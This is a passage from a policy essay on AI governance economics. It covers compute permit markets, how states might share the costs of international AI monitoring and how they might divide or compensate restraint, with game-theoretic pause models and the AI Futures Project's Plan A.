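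Permits to build also favour companies that already own hardware, unless existing chips need permits too. That advantage would fade quickly if the total stock doubled every year, because today's chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

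### Too many permits

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 with more permits than companies needed. Prices crashed and critics declared the experiment a failure, as Christoph recounts, but regulators then tightened the cap. Emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47 per cent, though other climate policies presumably helped.

In the two-firm example, permits sell for $2 million at a cap of 199 units but are worthless at 201, so a small error in the cap can eliminate their value. Real prices would fall less abruptly, because some uses of compute are worth more than others, but a regulator that sets the cap before it knows the demand will sometimes get it wrong. Companies that expect free permits also have a reason to exaggerate their plans. A minimum auction price would help, because the government would keep any permits that didn't sell at that price. The EU had years to correct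 its mistake, but an AI regulator might not have that long if developers used cheap permits to train the systems that worried it most.

### Split runs and uncounted chips

If permits for a large training run would cost $100 million, a developer could avoid paying by splitting the run into pieces below the threshold, unless the regulator counts the pieces together, as Illinois does for its audits. The regulator would also need a rule for a small model trained on a large model's answers, because the small model benefits from training that isn't counted in its own total.

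Plan A avoids this difficulty by licensing hardware regardless of how its owner uses it. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining gap is consumer electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its present level, governments under Plan A would extend the permits to consumer chips, require a design that cannot train AI, or do both.

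### Rich firms that buy up the permits

Christoph expects trade to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses. But a developer will also buy permits to keep them from a rival. In the example, A would sell its last 50 permits for a little over $100 million. If B expected to gain billions by reaching the next generation of AI first, it could buy them, leave them unused and end A's training. This might slow the race, but it would leave one company in control of the technology. University researchers who need large models for safety work could also lose out to companies with more money.

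A limit on how many permits one owner may hold would prevent the worst of this. Permits should probably also expire at the end of each period. Bornstein and Bedi let companies save allowances for later years, as carbon markets do. That is fairly harmless when the allowances cover the everyday running of models. But if they cover training, a developer that saved 20 units a year for five years could use 100 units in a single run and produce a far more capable model than the yearly cap was meant to allow.

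### Algorithms that do more with each permit

A permit limits the number of calculations a developer can run, but a better algorithm needs fewer calculations for the same result. If efficiency doubled every year, a cap of 150 units would allow as much after three years as 1,200 units did at the start. To prevent that, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 75 units after one year, about 38 after two, and about 19 after three.

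Scarcity may also speed up the improvement. Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese developer DeepSeek for finding ways to match leading models at a fraction of their cost when it had limited access to the best American chips. Such gains help anyone who wants to save electricity, but they are a serious problem for a regulator trying to limit capability.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow research on algorithms, and that most of this research depends on large amounts of compute to make progress. If they are right, a cap slows both hardware and algorithms, which gives the regulator time to adjust it. No permit scheme will stop the breakthrough, though, if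 a small team can make it on ordinary machines.

Even in the better case, companies will fight each reduction in the cap. Schwartz warns that permit holders come to see their permits as property and demand compensation when a government takes them away, and recommends that laws call the permits licences. A regulator could also issue permits as percentages of each year's cap, as many fisheries do with shares of the annual catch. A developer with a tenth of the permits would then be entitled to 15 units under a cap of 150 and 7.5 under a cap of 75, and would have known when it bought the permits that its entitlement could fall.

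## Dividing the cost of international monitoring among states

A government that caps AI training at home will want to know whether other governments are doing the same. To find out, states would need inspectors, a register of who holds which chips, tests they all trust, and scientists to interpret the results. No state can tax another for this work, so international bodies usually raise the money through assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments set by an agreed scale.

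The examples here divide an invented monitoring budget of $500 million a year, which is large by current standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly building weapons, and its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts the cost of this work at about €172 million for 2026.

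States already divide similar costs in four ways.

| Model | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | Every member | A share based on national income |
| IAEA inspections | Every member | Nearly the same share, with a discount for the poorest |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Countries that have chemical weapons | The cost of destroying them and of checking that they did |
| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund | Developed countries | Enough to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs |

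### The UN scale

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's rate for 2025 to 2027. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Average each country's national income over three years and over six years, and use both results.
2. Subtract an allowance for foreign debt if the country is not rich.
3. If income per person is below the world average, reduce the country's income by 80 per cent of the gap. Richer countries make up the difference.
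4. Apply the limits. Nobody pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

The third step makes a large difference. A country with half the average income per person has a gap of 50 per cent, so it gets a discount of 40 per cent. People in India earn roughly a fifth of the world average, so the discount removes almost two thirds of India's income from the calculation and leaves it with a rate of 1.106 per cent.

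The United States pays the maximum of 22 per cent, although it earns about a quarter of the world's income. China pays 20.004 per cent, up from about 15 per cent in the previous three years. On a $500 million budget, the United States would owe $110 million, China $100 million and Japan about $35 million. A country at the minimum rate would owe $5,000.

### The IAEA's fading discount

The IAEA bases members' contributions on the UN scale of assessments but charges its largest payer 25 per cent, which lowers most other members' rates by about 4 per cent. It then splits its budget of roughly €439 million into inspections and other work, such as help with nuclear medicine.

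Poorer members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to get a substantial discount, known as shielding, on their share of inspection costs. In 2000 the members decided to end it. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) sorted shielded countries into four groups, mainly by income per person, and phased out their discounts over 7, 12, 17 and 25 years. Only the least developed countries still get a discount. They pay 88 per cent of their normal rate, and 32 richer members cover the shortfall.

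The remaining discount on dues saves a country with a rate of 0.01 per cent only about €2,000 a year, and all the discounts together probably cost the richer members less than €100,000. An AI agency could easily afford to copy it, but the UN scale already keeps poor countries' contributions low. Setting up its own chip register and training officials would cost a poor country more than its dues, and the discount does not cover those expenses.

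### Making the possessor pay

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country with chemical weapons pays to destroy them and normally also pays for the international inspectors who check the stores and watch the destruction. All members share the inspectorate's other costs, using a version of the scale that sets their UN dues. A state that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory has to pay for those too, so Japan has been funding the destruction of shells its army left in China.

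The rule assigns costs by contribution to the risk, but it can fail when the possessor has no money. Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford to destroy its chemical weapons. Other countries wanted the weapons gone quickly, so they paid for most of the operation through voluntary funds and sent ships to remove the chemicals.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a host-pays rule, under which each state pays in proportion to the AI computing clusters on its territory. The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons have no lawful use, and a state that possesses them stops paying once it has destroyed them. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. AI chips earn money and their number keeps growing, so a host would pay every year but could also afford it more easily.

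### The same budget by location

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives almost the same split for March of that year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent.

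| | Share on the UN scale | Payment | Share by location | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $110 million | 75% | $375 million |
| China | 20.0% | $100 million | 15% | $75 million |
| The 27 EU states | 22.2% | $111 million | Under 5% | Under $25 million |
| Everyone else | 35.8% | $179 million | Over 5% | Over $25 million |

The host-pays rule costs the United States an extra $265 million because American companies have built most of the large clusters, many of them at home, and because the 22 per cent ceiling no longer limits its share. China saves $25 million because its share of the world's AI computing is smaller than its share of the UN budget. American export controls are part of the reason. The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in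 2026. Keeping chips out of China would therefore shift some of the monitoring cost from China to the United States.

Europe would gain the most from the change, because under the UN scale its member states would together pay slightly more than the United States to monitor an industry located mostly outside Europe.

China's bill also depends on which chips count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth, which would make its bill $62.5 million. That estimate includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The top of its range is more than two and a half times the bottom, so states would argue every year over a bill based on it.

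These shares can also change quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that China had about 40 per cent of the total at the start of 2022, though gaps in the data may have inflated that figure. If the figure was right, China's payment would have fallen from $200 million to $75 million in about three years. UN rates stay fixed for three years at a time, which makes budgets easier to plan.

### Location, ownership and hidden chips

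A host-pays rule charges the state where a data center is located, but someone else may control the computing. For example, one campus planned in Abu Dhabi could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it and operate it with several American companies. The United Arab Emirates would owe the whole charge, even if Americans used most of the chips.

Under an owner-pays rule, the state where the owner has its headquarters would pay. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The United States would therefore owe at least $355 million, so switching from location to ownership would not help it much. The switch would matter more to small countries that lease land and sell electricity to foreign companies. The argument for still charging these countries is that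 only the host can admit inspectors.

Charging states per data centre would be simpler than charging them per chip, but much less fair. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Under a charge per site, a small server building would add as much to a state's share as a campus with half a million AI chips.

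A more serious objection to host-pays is that it rewards a state for hiding chips from the agency that is supposed to find them. But the reward would be small. The world's AI compute is equivalent to about 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Spread evenly, a $500 million annual budget comes to about $29 a year per H100-equivalent. One H100 costs around $31,000, so a state that hides chips is probably doing it for some reason other than the savings.

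States could also combine the two scales, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Suppose $300 million of the budget pays for inspecting data centres and $200 million pays for the register, shared evaluations and scientific work. If host states pay for the inspections and all states share the rest on the UN scale, the United States would owe $269 million and China $85 million. The American nuclear regulator divides its fees similarly, between work for one company and work for all of them.

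The mixed rule seems the fairest of these, because American data centres would take up most of the inspectors' time. The United States could recover its share from developers through a fee like New York's, whereas a country with no frontier developers would have to use general taxation. But the United States would still pay well over twice what it would under the UN scale, and it may see little reason to agree when its cooperation is what the other states need most.

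### Paying for poorer countries' extra costs

None of these scales helps a country that can afford its dues but not its own inspectors. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addresses this problem through a separate Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into the fund, using the UN scale to divide the total among themselves. It covers developing countries' agreed incremental costs, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer gas. Donors agreed to a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year.

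"Agreed" means that the fund and the country settle which costs count before the fund pays. Suppose a country would spend $1 million on customs records for computer chips anyway, and a full chip register with trained inspectors costs $4 million. The fund would pay the $3 million difference. If 40 countries each needed that much, the total would be $120 million, almost a quarter of the hypothetical budget.

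Rich countries would have a selfish reason to pay, since weak supervision abroad puts them at risk too. But they would probably not accept the Montreal Protocol's list of recipients, which classes China as a developing country. China has received more from the protocol's fund than any other country. An AI fund that copied the list could pay China, one of the two leading AI powers, to register its own chips. Excluding any state with more than a set amount of compute, whatever its income, would make more sense.

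### What the AI proposals say about money

Most proposals for international AI bodies describe their powers in far more detail than their budgets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few with a funding clause. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for those above 10²², and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility.

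Members of an Executive Council would pay for the treaty's regular budget through assessed contributions and decide the scale themselves. At first the council would consist of only the United States and China. The funding clause gives no total and no formula, so the two would have to agree on one. These are their payments towards $500 million under three possible rules:

| Rule | United States | China |
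|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $250 million | $250 million |
| In proportion to their UN rates | $262 million | $238 million |
| In proportion to their AI clusters in 2025 | $417 million | $83 million |

The council decides by consensus, so either country could block the budget, but two governments can agree on a budget faster than 193 can. Economists call states like these a privileged group when they gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not anyone else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might treat AI safety this way, by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. The treaty's other members would pay nothing towards the regular budget and would have no vote on it.

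Much of the cost would not appear in that budget. The United States and China would each run and pay for their own intelligence and verification work alongside the shared body. Every member would also have to find its chips and move them into declared facilities within 120 days, but the article requiring this does not specify who pays. Scher and colleagues note that the American government might have to compensate owners if it seized private chips, in which case taxpayers would bear the cost.

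Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Countries would join mainly to get access to advanced chips. The early stages might need little joint funding, because each institute could pay its own staff to run shared evaluations. This would favour countries that already have a good institute, since the countries running the tests would have the most say in how they work.

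Blomquist and colleagues say that treating AI safety as a global public good points towards new funding mechanisms, but they deliberately recommend no specific policy and offer no scale for dividing the cost among states.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. States pay no separate assessment for the panel, which relies on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions. That may be enough for a body that reviews research and has no inspectors. The United States, the UN's largest payer, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it would have resisted a compulsory charge.

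The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. Its target is $3 billion, to be raised through voluntary contributions. The fund is meant to widen access to AI, not to pay for monitoring, although some of the training could help a country supervise its own data centres.

### Late payments and withdrawal

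States do not always pay the shares they have agreed to. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, members owed the UN $1.586 billion in regular dues on 1 December 2025, including $709 million from earlier years. The UN has a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026 and is cutting 2,900 posts.

Until recently, the UN's rules made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than planned, it had to return the difference to its members, even when it underspent because they had not paid. The Manila Times (2026) reported that in June 2026 the General Assembly barred members from demanding unspent money back before paying their contributions.

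The IAEA has a similar problem. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by John Carlson and John Tilemann in The Korea Times, reports that the United States and China are together responsible for about 45 per cent of the agency's budget and increasingly pay late. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. Members lose their vote once they are more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think this rule has been enough to prevent long defaults, but it doesn't penalize a state for paying 18 months late.

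AI monitoring would depend on the same two countries for funding. If both paid six months late, an agency on the UN scale would be $105 million short halfway through the year. Under the host-pays rule, it would be $225 million short, which is almost all the money it needed by then. A ceiling on the largest share therefore protects an agency's independence, even though it undercharges the largest payer. Requiring each member to deposit a year's dues in advance would also help by giving the agency time to react.

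Belfield's agency may allow a stronger penalty, since a state that needs imported chips could lose access to them if it did not pay. This might work on most countries, but it is unlikely to work on the United States, where Nvidia is based.

A large member can also leave, and the remaining members then have to pay more or accept a smaller budget. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 with about $260 million in unpaid dues, by the organisation's count. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) uses the UN scale, but the United States has never joined, so other members pay higher rates than they do at the UN. Afghanistan's rate, for example, rises from 0.005 to 0.007 per cent. If the United States left an AI agency that kept its budget at $500 million and its ceiling at 22 per cent, China's payment would rise from $100 million to $110 million and Japan's from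 about $35 million to $47 million. The agency would also no longer be able to inspect most of the world's AI clusters.

### Voluntary money and what donors want

When assessed contributions fall short, agencies seek voluntary ones. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, from the IAEA, does not increase the budget even for inflation, despite growing demand for the agency's services, and it marks some activities as unfunded unless donors pay for them. Carlson and Tilemann describe how governments that insisted on tight budgets then gave extra money to the programmes they cared about. The United States has long been a major donor of this kind, and China has become one too.

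Voluntary funding keeps useful work going, but it lets donors choose what gets done. Suppose a government offers an AI agency $50 million on condition that it spends the money inspecting a rival's data centres. Even if every inspection were justified, the rival would have good reason to think the agency was working for the donor. Money from developers would be worse, because the agency would depend on companies whose models it has to judge.

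An AI agency should probably pay for all its inspections from assessed contributions and accept voluntary money only for training and equipment in poorer countries. The Multilateral Fund limits its donors' influence through a committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. A decision that goes to a vote needs a majority in both groups, so donors can refuse to pay for a project but cannot impose one.

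## Dividing restraint among states

A government that helps pay for inspectors can find the cost in its accounts. If it also makes its developers train smaller models, or wait, it gives up things that no budget records, such as a technological lead, faster growth and perhaps a military advantage. These can matter far more than what it pays for inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an extreme example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. A state may therefore accept a strict limit that binds its rival equally but refuse a mild one that doesn't.

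### What a leader loses by stopping alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a leading country could stop before a rival overtook it. The rival starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the rival gets closer. If the rival's own research runs at a constant speed, the calculation is:

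catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the rival's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13 per cent and *u* at 3.9, the rival needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The leader could also slow down without stopping. In the full model, a leader using just under 1 per cent of its compute for capability research, instead of 50 per cent, would prevent the rival from overtaking it but would keep almost no lead.

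A country that slows down alone can make the world more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the rival keeps racing, the probability of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, and the rival then reaches the same dangerous level.

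A 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers the combined probability to 29 per cent if only the leader stops and 27 per cent if both countries do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, because neither country loses ground. A 24-month joint pause lowers the probability to 7 per cent. This assumes that the first country to finish the technology can somehow end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the probability after the same pause is 79 per cent.

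### Five ways to divide a limit

Suppose three states expect to have 320 units of compute between them in two years and agree to limit the total to 160. The leader has 70 units today, the follower has 20, and a third state, which has no frontier developers, has 10. Their populations are 300 million, 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 200 | 100 | 20 |
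| Each state cuts its plans by half | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Each state keeps its present share | 112 | 32 | 16 |
| Equal ceilings | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Ceilings by population | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| A common limit on capability, none on compute | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The leader keeps the most compute under a shared total if the agreement freezes present shares. It would still have 3.5 times as much as the follower, but only twice as much without an agreement. The United States is in a similar position. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment call its large lead in AI clusters fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition at home. A freeze would protect that lead from competition, which gives China a good reason to reject it.

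Equal percentage cuts are less neutral than they sound because the result depends on the starting point. If states cut from what they have today, they keep their present shares. If they cut from what they plan to build, the follower does better because it plans to grow faster. The follower could also exaggerate its plans. If it wanted 100 units, it could claim to be planning 200, accept a 50 percent cut, and still build 100.

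Equal ceilings bring the follower level with the leader, which loses almost three quarters of its planned compute. The third state cannot use most of its allowance, so it gains much only if it is allowed to sell or lease the rest. Ceilings set by population would favour the third state even more, giving it 80 units when it plans to use 20. The leader would have little reason to accept such ceilings, because it would have to switch off most of its existing machines or pay other states for permission to run them.

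A common limit on capability lets every state build data centres but forbids any of them to train a model above an agreed level. The leader gives up the most because it must wait at the limit while others catch up. The follower draws level with the leader, which it might not have done by racing. The third state was not going to train such a model anyway, and it may get better prices when more suppliers offer models of similar quality. Since capability is hard to measure, an agreement may have to limit the size of training runs instead, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty. Such a limit would leave current, safe applications available.

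Alternatively, each country could stop at its current level of capability. That would preserve the leader's advantage in capability, much as freezing shares of compute would preserve its advantage there.

### One state's limits for everyone else

The United States has already tried to set compute limits country by country. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy advanced American chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries each faced a basic ceiling through 2027 equal to the computing power of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s.

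Countries in the middle group all had the same ceiling, with the usual drawback that it ignored population. It allowed Switzerland one chip for about every 180 people and India one for about every 29,000. Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and approved companies could exceed it. A government could also double its allowance by aligning its export controls and security rules with those of the United States.

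The United States wrote the rule for its own advantage and set no ceiling on its total compute. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute at home. The aim was to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and friendly countries and make others rely on American suppliers. Nobody offered the restricted countries a vote or compensation.

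According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, US policy assumes, among other things, that Washington can make other countries dependent on its technology and set conditions on their access to compute. This works only while buyers have no good alternative and successive US administrations agree on the conditions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set such conditions, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule.

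Hardware restrictions may also delay a rival less than supporters hope. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the rival's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so protecting algorithms from theft could help the leader more.

### How long two powers can keep a pause

Gan also asks whether two countries that agreed to pause would keep their promise. Both stop capability research where they are and continue safety research. Each can then end up in one of four situations:

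| Situation | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values leave out the cost of monitoring and depend on inputs that Gan chose. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one does and 40 per cent if both race. Racing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

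Each country gains 1.5 from the pause but could gain another 0.7 by cheating successfully. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

"In time" means before a cheating follower catches up with the paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster and inspectors have less time to find it. The monitoring that deters cheating therefore becomes more expensive:

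| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation holds only while monitoring costs each country no more than it gains. In the main example, that lasts until month 18.9. Other assumptions give very different dates:

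| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
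| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 45 per cent | 25.7 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of the pause to about 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. The calculation applies only up to 31.8 months. Beyond that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

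None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and takes the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that:

- inspectors' findings are always true and public;
- monitoring costs only money and staff, although inspectors might also learn military secrets;
- a temporary lead is enough to win control;
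- a leader that cheats always needs 12 months to succeed.

If growing compute also shortens the leader's 12 months, cooperation can end at month 12.4. If control instead went to the first country to surpass human scientists, the follower's cheating would fail in the main scenario, because the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first.

The catastrophe probabilities matter even more. The main example assumes a 40 per cent risk from a race, but Gan's own simulation gives 80 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. With those figures, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible.

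Governments may also want more certainty than the model requires. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would escape detection about two times in three. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require six times as much monitoring at the start and cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. Even when cooperation can hold, each country will race if it expects the other to.

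The length of a pause depends partly on how the countries share control. In the model, a pause preserves the share of control each country would win in a race. If the follower expects only 45 per cent, it gains less from pausing and more from cheating. The leader may therefore be more willing to sign an agreement that preserves its advantage, but the follower may find that agreement harder to keep.

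### What Plan A gives each side

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let China catch up. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both can inspect. They would make their algorithms public but keep the trained models secure. A shared limit on AI capability would rise until the mid-2030s, then stop at about the level of the best human experts. Domestic permit auctions would limit the growth of hardware and robots.

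*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Davidson, 2026) uses the project's figures to put the United States' share of the world's compute before the deal at 80 per cent and China's at 8 per cent. By 2040 their shares would be 35 and 20 per cent. The world's total would grow about 10,000-fold over the decade, so the United States would still have more than 4,000 times as much compute as before. It would give up relative power, but both countries would have far more compute than they have now.

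Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, argues that China would accept the deal because it shares some American fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Dave Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably refuse the concessions that would make the deal attractive to China. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspections that expose military research.

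Davidson supports the basic idea of Plan A but worries about what happens if it collapses, because China would by then have nearly caught up in both compute and algorithms. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator, but still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, responds that both countries would keep reserves of compute in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's data centres would be vulnerable to the other's forces. If the deal failed, each country would destroy the machines in its new data centres to keep the other from taking them, and both would fall back on their reserves.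 On Davidson's figures, America's advantage in compute would then return to ten to one, from less than two to one.

This reply protects America's lead in chips but not its lead in algorithms, since China could not unlearn what the United States had published. It also depends on governments being willing to destroy enormous wealth. Davidson points out that they would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or a cheating country could quickly rebuild. The plan puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years at about 50 per cent, so the fallback is very important.

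The other defence of Plan A is that the alternatives are worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent if Plan A is executed well, 50 per cent under uniform compute caps and 20 per cent with no slowdown. It argues that crude caps could not distinguish safety research from work on stronger models. The percentages are one person's estimates, though, and the 95 per cent figure depends on governments carrying out a very complicated plan well.

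The project also argues that Plan A is better for almost everyone except those who would otherwise gain the most power. But an American government might expect to be one of those exceptions. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that the scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the United States acts in the best interests of itself and the world. The project therefore explains how Washington might limit its losses if the deal failed, but not why it would sign.

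Limiting new chips during a pause might help with both problems. Davidson leans towards this approach because compute built under Plan A could make a race after a collapse up to 600 times as fast by 2040. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute would also give inspectors more time. But developers would have to improve their models through better algorithms, which are easier to steal and may be harder to make safe.

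### Paying states that give up development

States other than the United States and China may also need a reason to accept limits. An agreement has to offer each of them at least this much:

benefits needed = value of the development it gives up − harm its own restraint spares it − cost of staying outside

Suppose a state expects its own frontier programme to bring in $5 billion a year after costs, while restraint would spare it $1 billion a year in expected harm. It would need another $4 billion a year in benefits to join. If staying out would cost it $3 billion a year in trade penalties imposed by members, it would need only $1 billion in additional benefits.

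Access to models is probably the cheapest benefit to provide, because the developer has already trained them. But the recipient then depends on a foreign company or government that can cut off access. Chips give the recipient more independence, but it might use them to train a forbidden model, so they would have to come with inspections. Belfield's proposed agency would offer chips on roughly these terms.

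In Plan A, states that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of future wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, since other countries cannot do much with AI by themselves. Dave Friedman disagrees, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage because they help make chips, and would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. A poor country with no chip industry would have much less to bargain with, even if it was more exposed to accidents.

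Canada and Mongolia would receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy for hosting the data centres. But a great power might attack them, so a fair payment would have to cover that danger as well as the land and electricity.

A share of AI revenue is safer than a fixed payment if nobody knows how valuable AI will become, because the payment would rise with revenue. In the example, if the state's own programme became worth $50 billion a year, a promise of $4 billion would no longer keep the state in the agreement. Either kind of payment should probably come in yearly instalments, so that the payer can stop if the recipient breaks the rules, and the recipient can resume development if the money stops.

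States have accepted unequal restraint before. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. A state that gave up frontier AI could have a similar complaint if the leading states used its restraint to extend their lead.

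Trade penalties make it costly for countries to stay out of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, so those countries lost suppliers and customers. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips, cloud computing or access to models to countries outside it. This would also give developers less reason to move to a country without limits.

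Such penalties would work best against countries that import their chips. They would be weaker against China, which makes its own, and could encourage other countries to make theirs too. The countries imposing the penalties would also lose sales. Outsiders with no say in the rules would see little difference between these penalties and the Diffusion rule. A penalty is easier to defend if any state can end it by accepting limits that the states imposing it also obey.

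Diplomats are still far from negotiating such terms. Axios and Reuters reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. They did not agree to limit development or divide the cost of limiting it. Dave Friedman favours starting with small steps such as notifications, shared tests of dangerous capabilities and conditional relief from export controls. That relief could be the first compensation for restraint, because Washington could grant it without creating a fund and withdraw it if China broke its promises.

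## Where the comparison with emissions holds and where it fails

Governments have debated since the early 1990s how to divide the work of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and several schemes for AI borrow rules from that debate. A borrowed rule will work only if AI shares the feature of emissions that the rule depends on.

### What carries over

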